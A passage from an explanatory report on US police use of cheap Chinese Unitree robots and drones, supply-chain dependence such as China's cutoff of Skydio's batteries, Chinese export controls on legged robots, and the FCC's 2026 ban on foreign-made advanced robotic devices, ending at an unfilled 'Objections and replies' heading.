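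The best-documented police buyer of Unitree robots is the department in Topeka, Kansas. It paid $5,360 for its first in the summer of 2025 and later bought two more for $4,625.50 each, The Wire China reports. Officers send the robots ahead of them into dangerous places, such as a building where a suspect has barricaded himself. A police spokesman, Lieutenant Andrew Beightel, said that other companies' robots were much better but that Topeka could not afford them. The one Boston Dynamics robot that the Los Angeles police acquired in 2023 cost $277,918, about 19 times the $14,611 total for Topeka's three.

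The Wire China also names the police in Pullman, Washington, and Port St. Lucie, Florida, as buyers, without giving prices or purposes. It does not identify the model that any of the three departments bought. The clearest case outside the United States is the Go2 that police in Nottinghamshire, England, began testing in 2025. None of the four forces has publicly described how it keeps its robots off other police networks, though they may have taken unannounced precautions.

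The Port St. Lucie purchase exposes a gap in Florida's rule. The Florida House of Representatives' *Staff Final Bill Analysis* (2021) shows that state law defines a drone as an aerial vehicle, so the ban apparently does not cover walking robots. Florida police can apparently send a Unitree robot into a home even though they may not fly DJI drones, and researchers have published far more serious flaws in Unitree's robots than in DJI's current drones.

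The evidence for prisons is much weaker. In May 2025 the House Select Committee on China announced in *Trojan Horse Tech* (2025) that Unitree robots were active in American prisons and public safety departments, but it named no prison, model or purchase. The committee was asking for sanctions against Unitree at the time. CyberScoop reported that Matthew Malchano of Boston Dynamics similarly told Congress that Unitree was gaining police customers. He is well placed to notice lost sales, but he works for a competitor. Topeka's purchases show that the general claim about police is true, but nobody has publicly documented a prison's purchase in the same way.

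### How police use differs from military use

The US Army has also agreed to spend more than $60,000 on four Unitree robots since 2023. It justified one purchase as useful for research at the Army Research Laboratory. The laboratory has engineers who can take a robot apart, whereas Topeka sends its robots into people's homes.

Police drones and robots record suspects, victims, bystanders and the insides of houses, usually without consent. Some of the footage becomes evidence. An executive at Teledyne FLIR, which sells a competing drone that never connects to the internet, told Officer Magazine that officers rarely mind if China sees them arrest someone. The executive said they worry more about the chain of custody, the record showing that nobody has tampered with evidence. If an outsider could get into the machine that recorded a video, a defense lawyer could question whether the video was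 genuine, even if nobody had altered it.

Police also connect their drones to more than a controller. Lieutenant Mike Crabb of Orange County told the Florida hearing that his office kept everything it received from its drones off the internet and off the office's secure network. But the Florida Highway Patrol sends live video to its commanders, Orlando's drones stream to a crime center, and Collier County could fly a drone from an operations center 11 miles away. Live video is very useful in an emergency, but it requires the kind of connection that an offline policy is meant to prevent.

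Most departments have nobody to check such a connection. Broward's drone coordinator was also a computer forensics examiner, and he recommended isolating the drones from the network and keeping Chinese ones away from Secret Service protection work. Crabb told the senators that he was "not an IT guy". A department that chooses a robot because it is cheap probably can't afford a specialist to inspect it.

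### The police case for keeping their drones

The officers' best argument is that they can send drones into danger instead of people. Collier County's tactical team was helping another county when an armed man fired at it from inside a house and then stopped responding. The team sent in a drone to find out whether he was still alive, and he shot it down. If officers had gone in first, he might have shot one of them.

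Allen said Palm Beach County's drones had found many missing children near lakes and canals, where a helicopter could not have arrived in time. The county flew more than 100 drone missions a month before the ban and only five in the ten weeks after it. Broward could still send helicopters, but Wright said poorer counties probably had none.

Nobody has shown that a person died because Florida grounded its drones, or counted the lives the drones saved. The stories are still convincing evidence that police benefit from having a drone, but weaker evidence that it needs to be a DJI, since a working American drone would have gone into the same house and been shot down in the same way. Whether an American drone would work was a serious concern in 2023, because many of the replacements apparently did not work well, but it matters less now.

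Officers also argued that the data was harmless. Much of what police drones record in Florida is public anyway, and Broward pays companies to store its flight records so that it can release them on request. This argument is fair for footage of traffic accidents and mosquito control, but not for footage of a victim's bedroom or an undercover operation. There is also a risk that a future update could stop the drones from flying, however harmless the data is.

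Most of the witnesses wanted time more than a permanent exemption. Collier County promised to buy no more Chinese drones if it could use up the ones it had, and Crabb asked for the same chance. That would have cost much less than grounding every drone at once, and departments could have kept the old drones offline and away from sensitive work in the meantime. Wright introduced a bill to give departments until 2026. According to the Florida Senate's *SB 1514* (2023), the bill died in committee on May 5, 2023, a month after the rule took effect.

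## Chinese parts in drones and robots built elsewhere

In October 2024, China cut off the battery supply of Skydio, an American drone company. Police in Florida were giving up their Chinese drones at the time, and several of them chose Skydio's as replacements. Skydio builds its drones in California and had spent years moving its suppliers out of China. In *China's Sanctions on Skydio*, a note to customers, chief executive Bry calls batteries one of the few components still made in China.

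Kyiv Post reports that on October 10 China announced sanctions over arms sales to Taiwan against Skydio, two other American companies with military business, and ten executives. According to Bry, Skydio's only customer in Taiwan was the National Fire Agency. The Information's *Startups Gravitate to a New, Pentagon-backed Battery to Bypass China’s Chokehold* traces China's anger to Washington's approval of attack drones for Taiwan, so China may have sanctioned Skydio largely because of other companies' sales. Bry thought China wanted to eliminate a competitor, and both motives could have played a part.

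Skydio confirmed the loss of supply. Unnamed sources told the Financial Times that Chinese officials had visited Skydio's suppliers and ordered them to stop deliveries. Digitimes identifies the sole battery supplier as a subsidiary of the Japanese company TDK in Dongguan, China. Japanese ownership did not help Skydio, because the factory was within reach of the Chinese authorities.

Skydio had batteries in stock but expected no new source until spring 2025, so it limited customers to one per drone. It extended their software licenses, warranties and support to cover the wait for the rest. A drone with only one battery can't fly while that battery charges, which is a serious limitation during a long search. The rationing was still in force on February 25, 2025, according to DroneXL (2025). Lakeland approved its four Skydios that month.

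Skydio recovered. ASDNews' *Skydio Delivers the 1st Systems for Tranche 2 of the US Army* (2025) reports that by May 2025 the company had shipped its 55,000th drone and was delivering to the US Army. JBizNews' *Skydio CEO Declares Full Commitment to U.S. Manufacturing Amid China Sanctions* reports that in April 2026 Bry said production capacity, rather than parts, was the main limit on growth. By then Skydio had an Army order worth more than $52 million for over 2,500 drones, and investors valued the company at $4.4 billion. It is unclear exactly when the rationing ended or who makes the batteries now.

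Cutting off the supply required no backdoor. It is also much better documented than any of the feared attacks through Chinese firmware, because the affected company announced it. The cutoff was a clear example of what Bry meant when he wrote that China "will use supply chains as a weapon".

### India's cancelled contracts

In 2023 India's government barred domestic makers of military drones from using Chinese components, according to Reuters' *India bans military drone makers from using China-made parts*. It worried that a Chinese part might leak information or let somebody else take control of the drone. The military applied the rule through the terms of its tenders.

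In February 2025, Indian media reported that the government had cancelled three army contracts for 400 logistics drones because they contained Chinese parts. Punekar News' *India Cancels Rs 230 Crore Drone Contracts Over Chinese Components* (2025) lists 200 medium-altitude, 100 heavyweight and 100 lightweight drones. A company in Chennai had won the contracts in 2023 under emergency purchasing rules. Fulco's *India Scraps Orders For 400 Military Drones With Chinese Components* values the contracts at $26.3 million, or about $66,000 per drone. Each drone cost far more than an off-the-shelf Mavic but still contained Chinese parts.

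Accounts of India's cancelled deal for 400 drones rely heavily on unnamed officials. UAS Vision's *India Cancels $26M Deal for 400 Drones with Chinese Parts* repeats a Times of India report that blames local companies for using the parts. Firstpost's *After hacking incidents at border, India scraps deal for 400 drones* (2025) links the cancellation to reports of drone hacking along India's border.

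Those reports are weak evidence against the parts. An army can jam an enemy drone's radio so that it loses contact, or lead it astray with false satellite positioning signals, and both methods work on drones without Chinese parts. No public finding has traced the loss of an Indian drone to a particular part. The cancellation is easier to justify as enforcement of a purchasing rule, because enforcing the rule doesn't require proof that anyone misused the parts.

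Officials promised to screen military drones for Chinese parts, electronics and malicious code. Judging by public information, they seem to have set stricter conditions for individual purchases but not created a general certificate for drone makers. When the army chose a small drone from the Indian company ideaForge in 2025, it required all critical components to come from countries that share no land border with India, DroneLife reports. This rule excludes China without naming it. Two technical committees made several site visits to check compliance. Inspectors at a factory can learn much about where parts come from, but they would have to examine the firmware to find malicious code.

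### Hidden functions and withheld parts

Drones and robots contain some parts whose main risk is a loss of supply, as happened to Skydio, and others that might do something the buyer does not know about, as India feared. Several components fall somewhere in between.

| Part | Could it hide a function? | If the supply stops |
|---|---|---|
| Radio | Yes, it can send data and receive commands | The maker has to redesign the link |
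| Flight controller or main computer | Yes, its software moves the machine | The maker has to adapt or rewrite software |
| Camera | Yes, if it has its own processor, but it needs a connection to send anything | The maker has to fit and test another model |
| Motor speed controller | To a limited extent, since it runs firmware but normally has no radio | The maker has to fit and tune another model |
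| Motor or magnet | No | Production stops, while existing machines run until they wear out |
| Battery cell | No, though the electronics in a finished pack may run software | Production stops, and existing machines fly less as batteries age |

Stockpiling helps with the parts in the last two rows. A maker with two years' supply of motors has that long to find another supplier, and can test each motor on a bench to see whether it works. Stockpiling radios does not remove functions hidden inside them. An army that has inspected all of a drone's firmware may still have to stop building the drone if it runs out of magnets.

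The Pentagon's Blue UAS check originally exempted motors and batteries. It focused on "smart" parts, those that can transmit data, according to SOAA's *Pentagon’s “Trusted” Drone List Isn’t So American*. In November 2025, DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s growing list of ‘made in America’ drones has a loophole* reported, citing several sources, that most of the drones cleared under the program had Chinese motors. A former senior defense official quoted by FedScoop said the three main Chinese parts in these drones were motors, batteries and speed controllers, and called all three "dumb". The label doesn't quite fit speed controllers, because they contain a chip that converts the flight controller's commands into current for the motors, and faulty firmware on that chip could stop a rotor in flight.

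"If you don't have motors, you can't fly a drone," the official said. The Pentagon evidently came to agree, because as of June 2026 it had just closed the gap for motors, according to War on the Rocks' *At a Glance* (2026). Colonel Dustin Thomas of DCMA, the agency that now runs the list, said the military needs components from sources "that will continue to exist during conflict".

War on the Rocks credits the Pentagon's 2020 ban on Chinese flight controllers and their software with creating a strong group of domestic suppliers, and counts 17 American companies that make them. Some of these companies may be less independent of China than they seem, since companies largely report their own compliance. The ban did not cover motors, so drone makers could lawfully buy cheap Chinese ones and had little reason to pay an American factory to develop them. That gap in the rule stayed open for more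 than five years.

### Chinese export controls on drone parts and magnets

China cut off Skydio's batteries by pressuring individual suppliers. It also has general export rules, which it tightened for drones on August 5, 2026. The commerce ministry's Announcement No. 34, reprinted in the Shenzhen Commerce Development Promotion Center's trade bulletin (2026), requires strict case-by-case review of drones, their key parts and related technology bound for the United States if they are on China's list of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Exporters can no longer use simplified licensing for them. The announcement adds no parts to the list, so ordinary motors that were not already on it remain unlisted.

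Xinhua's *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to U.S* (2026) attributes the controls to national security and non-proliferation. But *China announces countermeasures against Washington* (Wu and Leung, 2026) reports that the ministry presented that day's measures as a response to American restrictions, including the FCC's ban on Chinese drones. The ministry also banned dealings with Compliance Testing, an Arizona laboratory that had worked with the FCC, and opened an investigation into imported printers and copiers whose drivers or firmware foreigners develop, test or maintain. Beijing thus raises the same objection to foreign office equipment that Washington raises to Chinese drones, though it may do so only because the objection is useful.

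China also has influence over drones built elsewhere through the magnets in their motors. Most drone motors use permanent magnets, and the strongest of these contain metals called rare earths. The Republic of Agora (2025) puts China's share of the world market for small drones and their components at about 80 percent, and describes a similar dominance in mining and processing rare earths. In April 2025 China began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths and for some magnets made with them. An American factory that builds its own motors can therefore still depend on Chinese export licenses for its imported magnets.

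### The new license for legged robots

In Announcement No. 63 of 2026, issued on November 30, China's commerce ministry and customs administration extended export controls to legged robots. From December 29, exporters will need a license for any robot that reaches one of the limits below. The rules apply to all destinations, whereas the August measure concerned only the United States.

| Feature | Walking robot | Robot with wheels on its legs |
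|---|---|---|
| Weight with battery and rated load | 80 kg or more | 80 kg or more |
| Weight without battery | 65 kg or more | 65 kg or more |
| Works reliably in extreme temperatures | At 55°C or above, or −30°C or below | Same |
| Radio set or satellite communication | Any | Any |
| Top speed | 20 km/h or more | 25 km/h or more |
| Range | 15 km or more | 25 km or more |
| Longest jump | 60 cm or more | 100 cm or more |
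| Highest obstacle it can climb | 30 cm or more | 80 cm or more |

The Chinese financial newspaper STAR Market Daily (2026) concludes that light civilian robots are unaffected. Unitree's Go2 is probably among them, though its jumping ability might require a license. The larger B2 almost certainly needs one, because Unitree advertises a top speed of more than 6 meters a second (21.6 kilometers an hour). The radio criterion is the hardest to interpret, since almost every commercial quadruped has Wi-Fi. The Chinese term usually refers to a two-way radio set, and the newspaper's conclusion makes sense only if Wi-Fi does not meet the criterion.

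Very few robot joints now need a license, although early reports suggested that joints in general do. The announcement defines an integrated joint as a self-contained drive module with a motor, a gearbox, a position sensor and drive electronics. A joint needs a license only if its maker designed it specially for one of the controlled robots and its peak torque, or turning force, is more than 200 newton-meters and more than 100 newton-meters per kilogram of its own weight. A 20-kilogram weight hanging from the end of a horizontal one-meter arm produces a torque of roughly 200 newton-meters. A joint with a peak torque of 210 newton-meters would exceed both limits only if it weighed less than 2.1 kilograms. The announcement does not cover separate motors, magnets or battery cells.

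SecurityLab (2026), a Russian technology site, warned in a headline that Beijing could now cut off the supply of Chinese joints for American robots. It cites Tesla, which still depends on Chinese suppliers for its Optimus humanoid. But the announcement exempts two-legged robots that cannot be joined into a controlled machine, so a joint designed only for a humanoid seems to be exempt as well. China could still block such a delivery informally, as happened to Skydio, but the announcement doesn't give it the means to.

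The controls on software and technology are much broader. They apply to anything specially designed for legged robots "of all types". The announcement defines these as robots that move on one or more legs, which includes humanoids. Four kinds of software need a license: robot operating systems, simulators, platforms that link robots to cloud servers, and systems for collecting data and training models. Ten kinds of technology also need one, from the design of arms, hands and flexible joints to sensors, navigation and the coordination of several robots. Motion control is also on the list, with an exception for basic research.

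This could affect people who already own a Unitree robot. If Chinese officials treat a firmware update as an export of a robot operating system, Unitree would need a license to send one to a police department abroad. The state would then have formal power to refuse updates, including security fixes, even for a Go2 that needed no license when it was sold. The announcement does not mention updates, and a ministry that wants Chinese robots to sell well abroad has good reason not to restrict them. Foreign owners will probably have to see how officials apply the rule to learn whether updates need a license.

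Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026) quotes the ministry's explanation that the items have military uses such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal. American police buy quadrupeds for the same jobs. The ministry promised to approve applications that meet its requirements, so exports need a license but are not banned. Investors were still nervous, and Unitree's shares fell, according to Stan's *China robot export controls reach legged robots, joints and AI tools* (2026).

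### American research in Unitree's robots

Some of the technology that China now controls began in American laboratories. For a Reuters investigation published in August 2026, Martina spoke to a former US defense technology official and three leading researchers, including Gavin Kenneally of Ghost Robotics. They said Unitree had based its most successful quadrupeds on advances in leg movement that the Army Research Laboratory and other military programs had funded.

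The advances made legs simpler and cheaper. Industrial robot joints often combine a small motor with a lot of gearing, which makes them strong but stiff, and a hard landing can damage the gears. In the 2010s, university groups in Pennsylvania and at MIT built legs with larger motors and little or no gearing. These motors yield when the foot hits the ground, and the robot can estimate the force from the motor's current without an expensive sensor in the foot. The MIT group published its joint design and later its control software.

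Universities publish their work so that others can use it, and what Martina describes could have happened without theft. The US Army also benefited from funding the research, since Ghost Robotics came out of it. But Unitree, rather than an American company, turned the idea into a $1,600 robot, and it now sells quadrupeds by the thousands. Martina also reports that Chinese state television has shown an armed Unitree robot in an exercise with Chinese troops.

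The design's American origin gives the United States neither control over Unitree's updates nor a supply of motors. Manufacturers and their suppliers learn to make robot joints cheaply by making many of them, and that knowledge is harder to publish or copy than a design.

### What a robot without Chinese parts would cost

Good public figures for the Chinese share of a robot's cost are scarce. The bank Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that the parts for Tesla's second Optimus model would cost about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and about $131,000 without them. This estimate is for one humanoid that was not yet in mass production, and there seems to be no comparable estimate for a quadruped. The fraction of the $46,000 that goes to China also can't be calculated from these totals, because a part that costs $500 there might cost $600 or $3,000 elsewhere.

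Volume accounts for some of the difference. Unitree says it shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, while the research firm Omdia estimated that Tesla, Figure AI and Agility Robotics shipped about 150 each, according to SecurityLab. If equipping a factory to make joints cost $10 million, that would add about $1,800 to the cost of each robot for a company making 5,500, but about $67,000 for one making 150. This hypothetical example ignores later years' production, but it shows why a company that sells few robots struggles to match Chinese prices even if its engineers are just as good.

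American buyers are trying to create that volume for drone parts. In September 2026 the battery maker Amprius won a Pentagon grant of up to $75 million to produce drone batteries in the United States (Singsit, 2026, *Amprius wins up to $75m US DoW grant for drone battery production*). The Information reports that drone startups are also adopting a standard battery that the Pentagon supports. A standard should help a new factory get enough business to survive, because several small companies can order the same battery. A common battery would also have made Skydio's problem easier to solve, since a company that uses one can switch suppliers without redesigning the drone.

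Motors are likely to take longer. AgFunderNews' *USA Drone Motors emerges from stealth* describes a new company that plans to assemble motors in the United States and was already sending out samples for testing. Its founder lists battery cells, motors with their magnets, and speed controllers as the hardest parts to make entirely in the country. The company's first motors will not be fully American because it has trouble finding domestic rare-earth magnets and the special steel that motors need.

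## American bans on foreign-made drones and ground robots

The first American restrictions on foreign drones covered the government's own purchases. Section 848 of the defense act for 2020, which Congress passed in December 2019, barred the Pentagon from buying or operating drones made in China, or drones with Chinese flight controllers, radios, cameras or operating software. The American Security Drone Act, which became law in December 2023, extended the purchase ban to other federal agencies, with exceptions for work such as testing and counter-drone training. A second stage of that act took effect on December 22, 2025, requiring agencies to stop flying the Chinese drones they still had and barring police departments from spending federal grants on such drones.

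Neither law covered walking robots or limited what a police department could buy with its own money. The import bans that followed apply to nearly every buyer in the country except the federal government.

### How the Covered List works

The FCC decides which robots Americans can import because it regulates devices that emit radio waves. Its Covered List goes back to the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019. The FCC cannot list a product on its own judgment, but it must list any product that Congress or a national security body determines to pose an unacceptable risk. The FCC's *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) reprints the whole list. The list's first entries, from March 12, 2021, name five Chinese companies, including Huawei and the camera maker Hikvision.

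At first a listing mainly kept telecoms companies from spending federal subsidies on the equipment. Since February 2023 the FCC has also refused listed equipment new authorizations, which most electronic devices need before anyone may import or sell them. Violators risk fines and seizure of the goods, and willful violations can lead to criminal prosecution, according to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*. A listing normally doesn't affect earlier authorizations, so dealers can keep selling older models.

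Until December 2025 every entry on the list named a company. The entry added on December 22 instead covered drones made in any foreign country, along with eight categories of critical drone parts. It also covered all communications and video equipment from DJI and its Chinese competitor Autel. DJI is challenging its listing in court.

The FCC soon narrowed the entry. In early January 2026 it exempted drones and parts on the Pentagon's Blue UAS list, and those that meet the Buy American standard, a federal test of how much of a product is domestic. It later exempted toy drones. The FCC has since extended the first two exemptions until January 1, 2028 (Edwards, 2026, *FCC Extends Drone Exceptions, Seeks Comment on Foreign Military-Grade Drone Ban*).

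On July 21, 2026, the FCC proposed to stop further imports and sales of foreign "military-grade" drones, including models with valid FCC authorizations. The law firm Pillsbury sees this as a sign that the agency is willing to take back permissions it has given. In defining "military-grade", the FCC will have to decide whether the term covers the Mavic, a consumer camera drone that is also the usual reconnaissance drone of both armies in Ukraine. The FCC appears not to have adopted the proposal so far.

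### What counts as an advanced robotic device

On July 28, 2026, the FCC added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to the list, together with connected power inverters. The robot entry took effect at once. A machine has to meet all four parts of the definition, which Steptoe's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* sets out:

1. It is a mobile machine, such as a wheeled robot, a humanoid or a quadruped, that can move, navigate or avoid obstacles on the ground.
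2. It operates at a distance from a human operator or supervisor, in response to commands, sensor data or both.
3. It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including any ground station or docking station.
4. It contains a sensor that can perceive its surroundings, a network connection, and software that controls its autonomous navigation or movement, its perception, its data collection, or its remote command and control. The connection can be wired or wireless but must be capable of at least 200 kilobits a second in one direction. The software can run on the robot or elsewhere, and it includes firmware and the weights of AI models.

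The definition excludes connected road vehicles of any weight, vehicles that run only on rails, drones, and underwater vehicles that can operate without a person aboard. It also leaves out medical devices, from surgical robots to powered wheelchairs, and fixed robots for industrial or medical use, such as the arms on a car assembly line.

The weight limit is low enough to cover many household robots. According to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), the FCC confirms in its FAQ that robot vacuums and lawn mowers count if they meet the definition. A Unitree Go1 weighs about 12 kilograms, six times the limit.

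The 200-kilobit threshold is roughly where live video becomes practical, and ordinary Wi-Fi exceeds it many times over. The threshold applies to the connection's capacity, so a robot with Wi-Fi is covered even if it sends very little data. A maker could in theory escape the ban by using a slower radio, but few buyers would want a robot that could not send them video. A slower radio could still carry the status reports that Alias Robotics recorded from a Unitree G1, which averaged under 3 kilobits a second.

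Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training, which determine how it responds to input. The definition includes weights and software that run remotely, so a maker can't argue that a robot is a simple machine because its intelligence is on a server. But the wording does not restrict foreign weights themselves. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* notes that coverage depends entirely on where the hardware comes from. A robot built in Ohio from American parts could run firmware written in Hangzhou and get its updates from there without being on the list.

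### Three robots under the rule

Suppose Unitree releases a new quadruped in 2027 and builds it in China. The robot meets all four parts of the definition and is foreign-made, so it cannot get an FCC authorization without a Conditional Approval, an exemption that only the Pentagon can grant for robots. Morrison Foerster considers an application highly unlikely to succeed if the supply chain relies significantly on China, even if the company promises to build a U.S. factory.

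Dealers can still import, and police departments can still buy, any Unitree model that the FCC authorized before July 28, 2026. In its prospectus for a stock market listing, Unitree warned investors that future models might be shut out of the United States, but said its main existing products were still authorized, as Ma (2026) reports in *China’s Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions*. Each authorization applies to a specific model, so it does not cover a successor with a new name and a new radio. Stock already in a warehouse on July 28 doesn't qualify if the FCC had not yet authorized the model.

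An American company assembles the third robot in the United States from parts that cost $10,000, of which $6,000 goes to American suppliers. To count as domestic, a product must be made in the United States, and domestic parts must make up more than 65 percent of the cost of all its parts (75 percent for items delivered from 2029). This robot's share is 60 percent, so the law treats it as foreign-produced even though Americans designed and built it.

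The company can pass by replacing some of its $4,000 worth of foreign parts. How much it has to replace depends partly on what the American versions cost:

| Price of American replacements | Foreign parts to replace for 65% | Foreign parts to replace for 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the foreign parts | Just over $500 | Just over $1,500 |
| Twice as much | Just over $370 | Just over $1,200 |

The test measures domestic content by cost, so a company can pass it by replacing fewer foreign parts if the American substitutes are more expensive. If a robot has $6,000 of American parts out of $10,000 and the substitutes cost twice as much, the company can replace about $371 worth of foreign parts with $742 worth of American ones. The domestic share is then $6,742 out of $10,371, or slightly more than 65 percent. The higher cost doesn't make the robot safer, and the test gives the company a reason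 to start with the part that has the most overpriced American substitute. That could easily be a motor or a bracket, while the radio and the main computer stay foreign.

Some robots may also be exempt from the parts test. Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) explains that federal purchasing rules generally waive the test for commercial off-the-shelf goods if they are made in the United States. If the waiver applies here, the robot with 60 percent domestic parts passes as it is, and one with 10 percent might too. Steptoe describes the test without this exception, and K&L Gates reads the FCC's published answers as requiring more than 65 percent. Even with the waiver, a new model may struggle to qualify, because an off-the-shelf product must already sell in substantial quantities, and the company can't sell the robot in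 the United States until it has an authorization. Until the FCC settles the point, a careful manufacturer will probably plan to meet the 65 percent threshold.

Robot parts sold separately are not covered, whereas the drone entry lists critical parts separately. Another rule, which took effect on October 13, 2026, denies authorization to certain products that contain processing chips or similar components from companies named on the Covered List. The FCC used it that month to block two products with chips from a Huawei subsidiary. The July 28 list does not name Unitree, so an American company could still put a Unitree motor in its robot if the whole machine passed the Buy American test.

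### Software updates until 2029

The ban almost cut off security fixes for robots already in use. The maker of an authorized device can normally modify it through a "permissive change" instead of applying for a new authorization. In October 2025 the FCC stopped allowing such changes to anything on the Covered List. Once the list included robots, Unitree would have broken the rules by fixing a flaw in Go2 robots that Americans had bought legally.

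The FCC suspended this restriction for software and firmware on the day of the listing. The FCC's *Waiver of Prohibitions on Certain Class I and Class II Permissive Changes* (2026) allows updates that "mitigate harm to U.S. consumers", including security patches and changes that keep a robot working with new operating systems, until at least January 1, 2029. Drones received a similar waiver about a month after they were listed. That waiver originally ran only to the start of 2027, but in May the FCC extended it to 2029.

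Owners need these patches and only the maker can supply them, so its update channel has to stay open. The agencies behind the ban warned that someone could use foreign robots to watch Americans or could "remotely commandeer the robots". An update from the maker is one of the easiest ways to do either. The waiver relies on the maker to send only helpful updates, and the simpler class of permissive change generally requires no filing with the FCC. Unitree could send new firmware to the police in Topeka, Kansas, without anyone in the government examining it first.

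The FCC was still probably right to allow updates. Blocking them would have left known flaws open to attackers within Bluetooth range, to guard against an order from Beijing that nobody has shown to exist. The FCC could have reduced both risks by requiring an outside laboratory to check each update, as the Pentagon does for its cleared drones, but that would have needed money and staff that the waiver does not provide.

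Under the FCC's waiver, a police department that buys a Go2 in December 2026 is assured that updates will be permitted for just over two years. From the end of 2027, European law will normally require at least five years of security support. If the FCC does not extend the waiver, Unitree will need another permission to fix its older robots. If China's new export controls turn out to cover firmware, a security patch for a police robot could need both a Chinese license and an American waiver.

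### Conditional Approvals and the Intel waiver

A company that wants a Conditional Approval for a robot must apply by January 1, 2028. It must name every owner with at least 5 percent of its shares, give the nationality of its directors, and disclose any foreign government's money or influence. It must also list the robot's parts and where they come from, identify any supplier it could not replace, and say who is responsible for software updates. The company must also present a dated plan to build the robot in the United States, with figures for investment, hiring and factory space, and report its progress every quarter.

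Buyers could usefully ask the same questions about suppliers and updates. But K&L Gates finds that the approval process resembles a manufacturing commitment more than a technical security audit. Under the published requirements, no one has to try to break into the robot. An approval is therefore decent evidence about a company's ownership and supply chain, but weak evidence that its robot is hard to hack.

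*FCC Drone Ban Update Roundup* reports that the Pentagon granted the first approvals to drones and that the FCC announced them on March 18, 2026. A July FCC notice added two more drones, the Ayre CX from Exedy Globalparts and the Firefly from Parallel Flight Technologies, and several internet routers. On November 20 the FCC announced exemptions for 71 companies that make drones, routers, robots or inverters, but this total doesn't show how many robots have been approved. The Thai news site RYT9 (2026) reports that the companies promised to invest $4.4 billion and create 4,700 jobs as a condition.

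The first robotics waiver, in October 2026, went to the American chipmaker Intel. Intel moves materials around its chip plants on automated guided vehicles, which are mobile robots under the FCC's definition. *Intel requests FCC waiver from US foreign robot ban* (Hess, 2026) reports that the company asked for the waiver because it feared its machines would stop receiving equipment updates. The general waiver covers only software, so a new radio or sensor in an older robot needs separate permission.

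The FCC gave Intel a one-year waiver to keep using, servicing and modifying particular foreign-made vehicles at American plants, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Grants Intel One-Year Waiver for Specified AGVs at U.S. Semiconductor Facilities* (2026). Collins (2026) reports in *FCC grants Intel waiver for foreign-made robotic devices* that the agency wanted to avoid disrupting the supply of chips to Intel's customers. The law firm Wiley, in *Covered List Roundup*, takes the decision as a sign that the FCC will consider more such requests while it works on permanent rules for older equipment. A sheriff's office with one aging robot would probably find it harder to get a waiver than Intel, which could point to an industry that the government badly wants to keep in the country.

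### Unitree's alleged military ties and the bills in Congress

Members of Congress began pressing for action against Unitree well before the import ban. In May 2025 all the members of the House Select Committee on China, from both parties, signed a letter asking the administration to investigate the company and consider restricting it. They cited the remote-access service in the Go1. They also alleged that Unitree had ties to the Chinese military, pointing to its robots' appearances in military exercises and its links with institutions that do military research.

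Unitree has denied selling its robots to the Chinese military and describes them as civilian products. In October 2022, it joined Boston Dynamics and four other robotics companies in a public pledge not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots or help others do so.

The exercises show that Chinese soldiers have used Unitree robots, some armed, but not who supplied them. An army can buy a commercial quadruped through a dealer, and the US Marines mounted a rocket launcher on a Go1 without any suggestion that Unitree helped. Companies that sell robots to laboratories also commonly have links with research institutions. Contracts, delivery records or signs that engineers adapted robots for the army would be much stronger evidence, but the public case against Unitree contains little of this kind. The allegation is plausible, but Unitree's denial could also be true.

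In June 2026 House Republicans John Moolenaar, who chairs the China committee, and Jay Obernolte, along with Democrat Jennifer McClellan, introduced the Guarding the U.S. Against Adversarial Robotics Dominance Act, or GUARD Act. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the bill would require national security agencies to start reviewing humanoid and four-legged robots made by China or other countries, with the aim of blocking Chinese imports. The FCC's listing eight weeks later made much of the bill unnecessary, and it appears not to have passed either chamber.

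A second GUARD Act, the Guarding Unregulated AI Robots from Deployment Act, is section 163 of the House's version of the defense act for 2027, which the House passed on July 22, 2026. The section would stop the Pentagon from buying humanoid robots produced by foreign adversaries. Cleary Trade Watch's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) predicts that the practical effect will be limited because the Pentagon already faces other purchasing restrictions. In August the defense act still had to get through the rest of Congress, and section 163 does not appear to have become law since.

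Existing law and this bill leave a gap for federal purchases of four-legged robots. According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), the robot listing does not affect sales to federal agencies or their use of robots. The American Security Drone Act covers only aircraft, and section 163 covers only humanoids. The Army, which has already agreed to buy four Unitree robots, may therefore face fewer restrictions on buying a new four-legged Unitree robot than a retailer would. Other purchasing rules could still stop a particular sale.

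### The case for a ban by origin

The best reason to judge a robot by its country of origin is that the maker controls its updates. The maker's government could secretly order a change to the next update, and testing the robot today cannot remove that risk. The country where a maker operates rarely changes and is easy to check, so a rule based on it takes little effort to apply.

The agencies behind the robot ban also had better evidence than they had offered about drones. According to K&L Gates, they cited the backdoor in the Go1, the Bluetooth flaw in Unitree's later robots, and a 2026 vulnerability in thousands of household robots, evidently DJI's vacuum cleaners. Researchers and the companies have confirmed these weaknesses.

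A second reason for the bans is dependence on Chinese suppliers, which would be a risk even if every Chinese robot were secure. Chinese companies have about 85 percent of the world market for humanoid robots, according to an estimate in Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Bans Foreign-Made Humanoid Robots, Targeting China Over National Security*. If American warehouses and hospitals relied on Chinese robots, China could do much more damage by withholding parts than it did by cutting off Skydio's batteries.

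Acting early is also cheaper, because replacing machines already in service is expensive, as Florida found with its police drones. Few Americans own a humanoid or quadruped robot yet, so a ban on new models disrupts far fewer people now than it would in ten years. UC Today's *US Targets Chinese Humanoid Robots Over Hacking Fears* reports that AUVSI, the trade association for uncrewed vehicles, welcomed the decision and called the threat "real and documented". AUVSI's members include companies that gain from the ban, though that does not make the argument wrong.

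### Objections and replies

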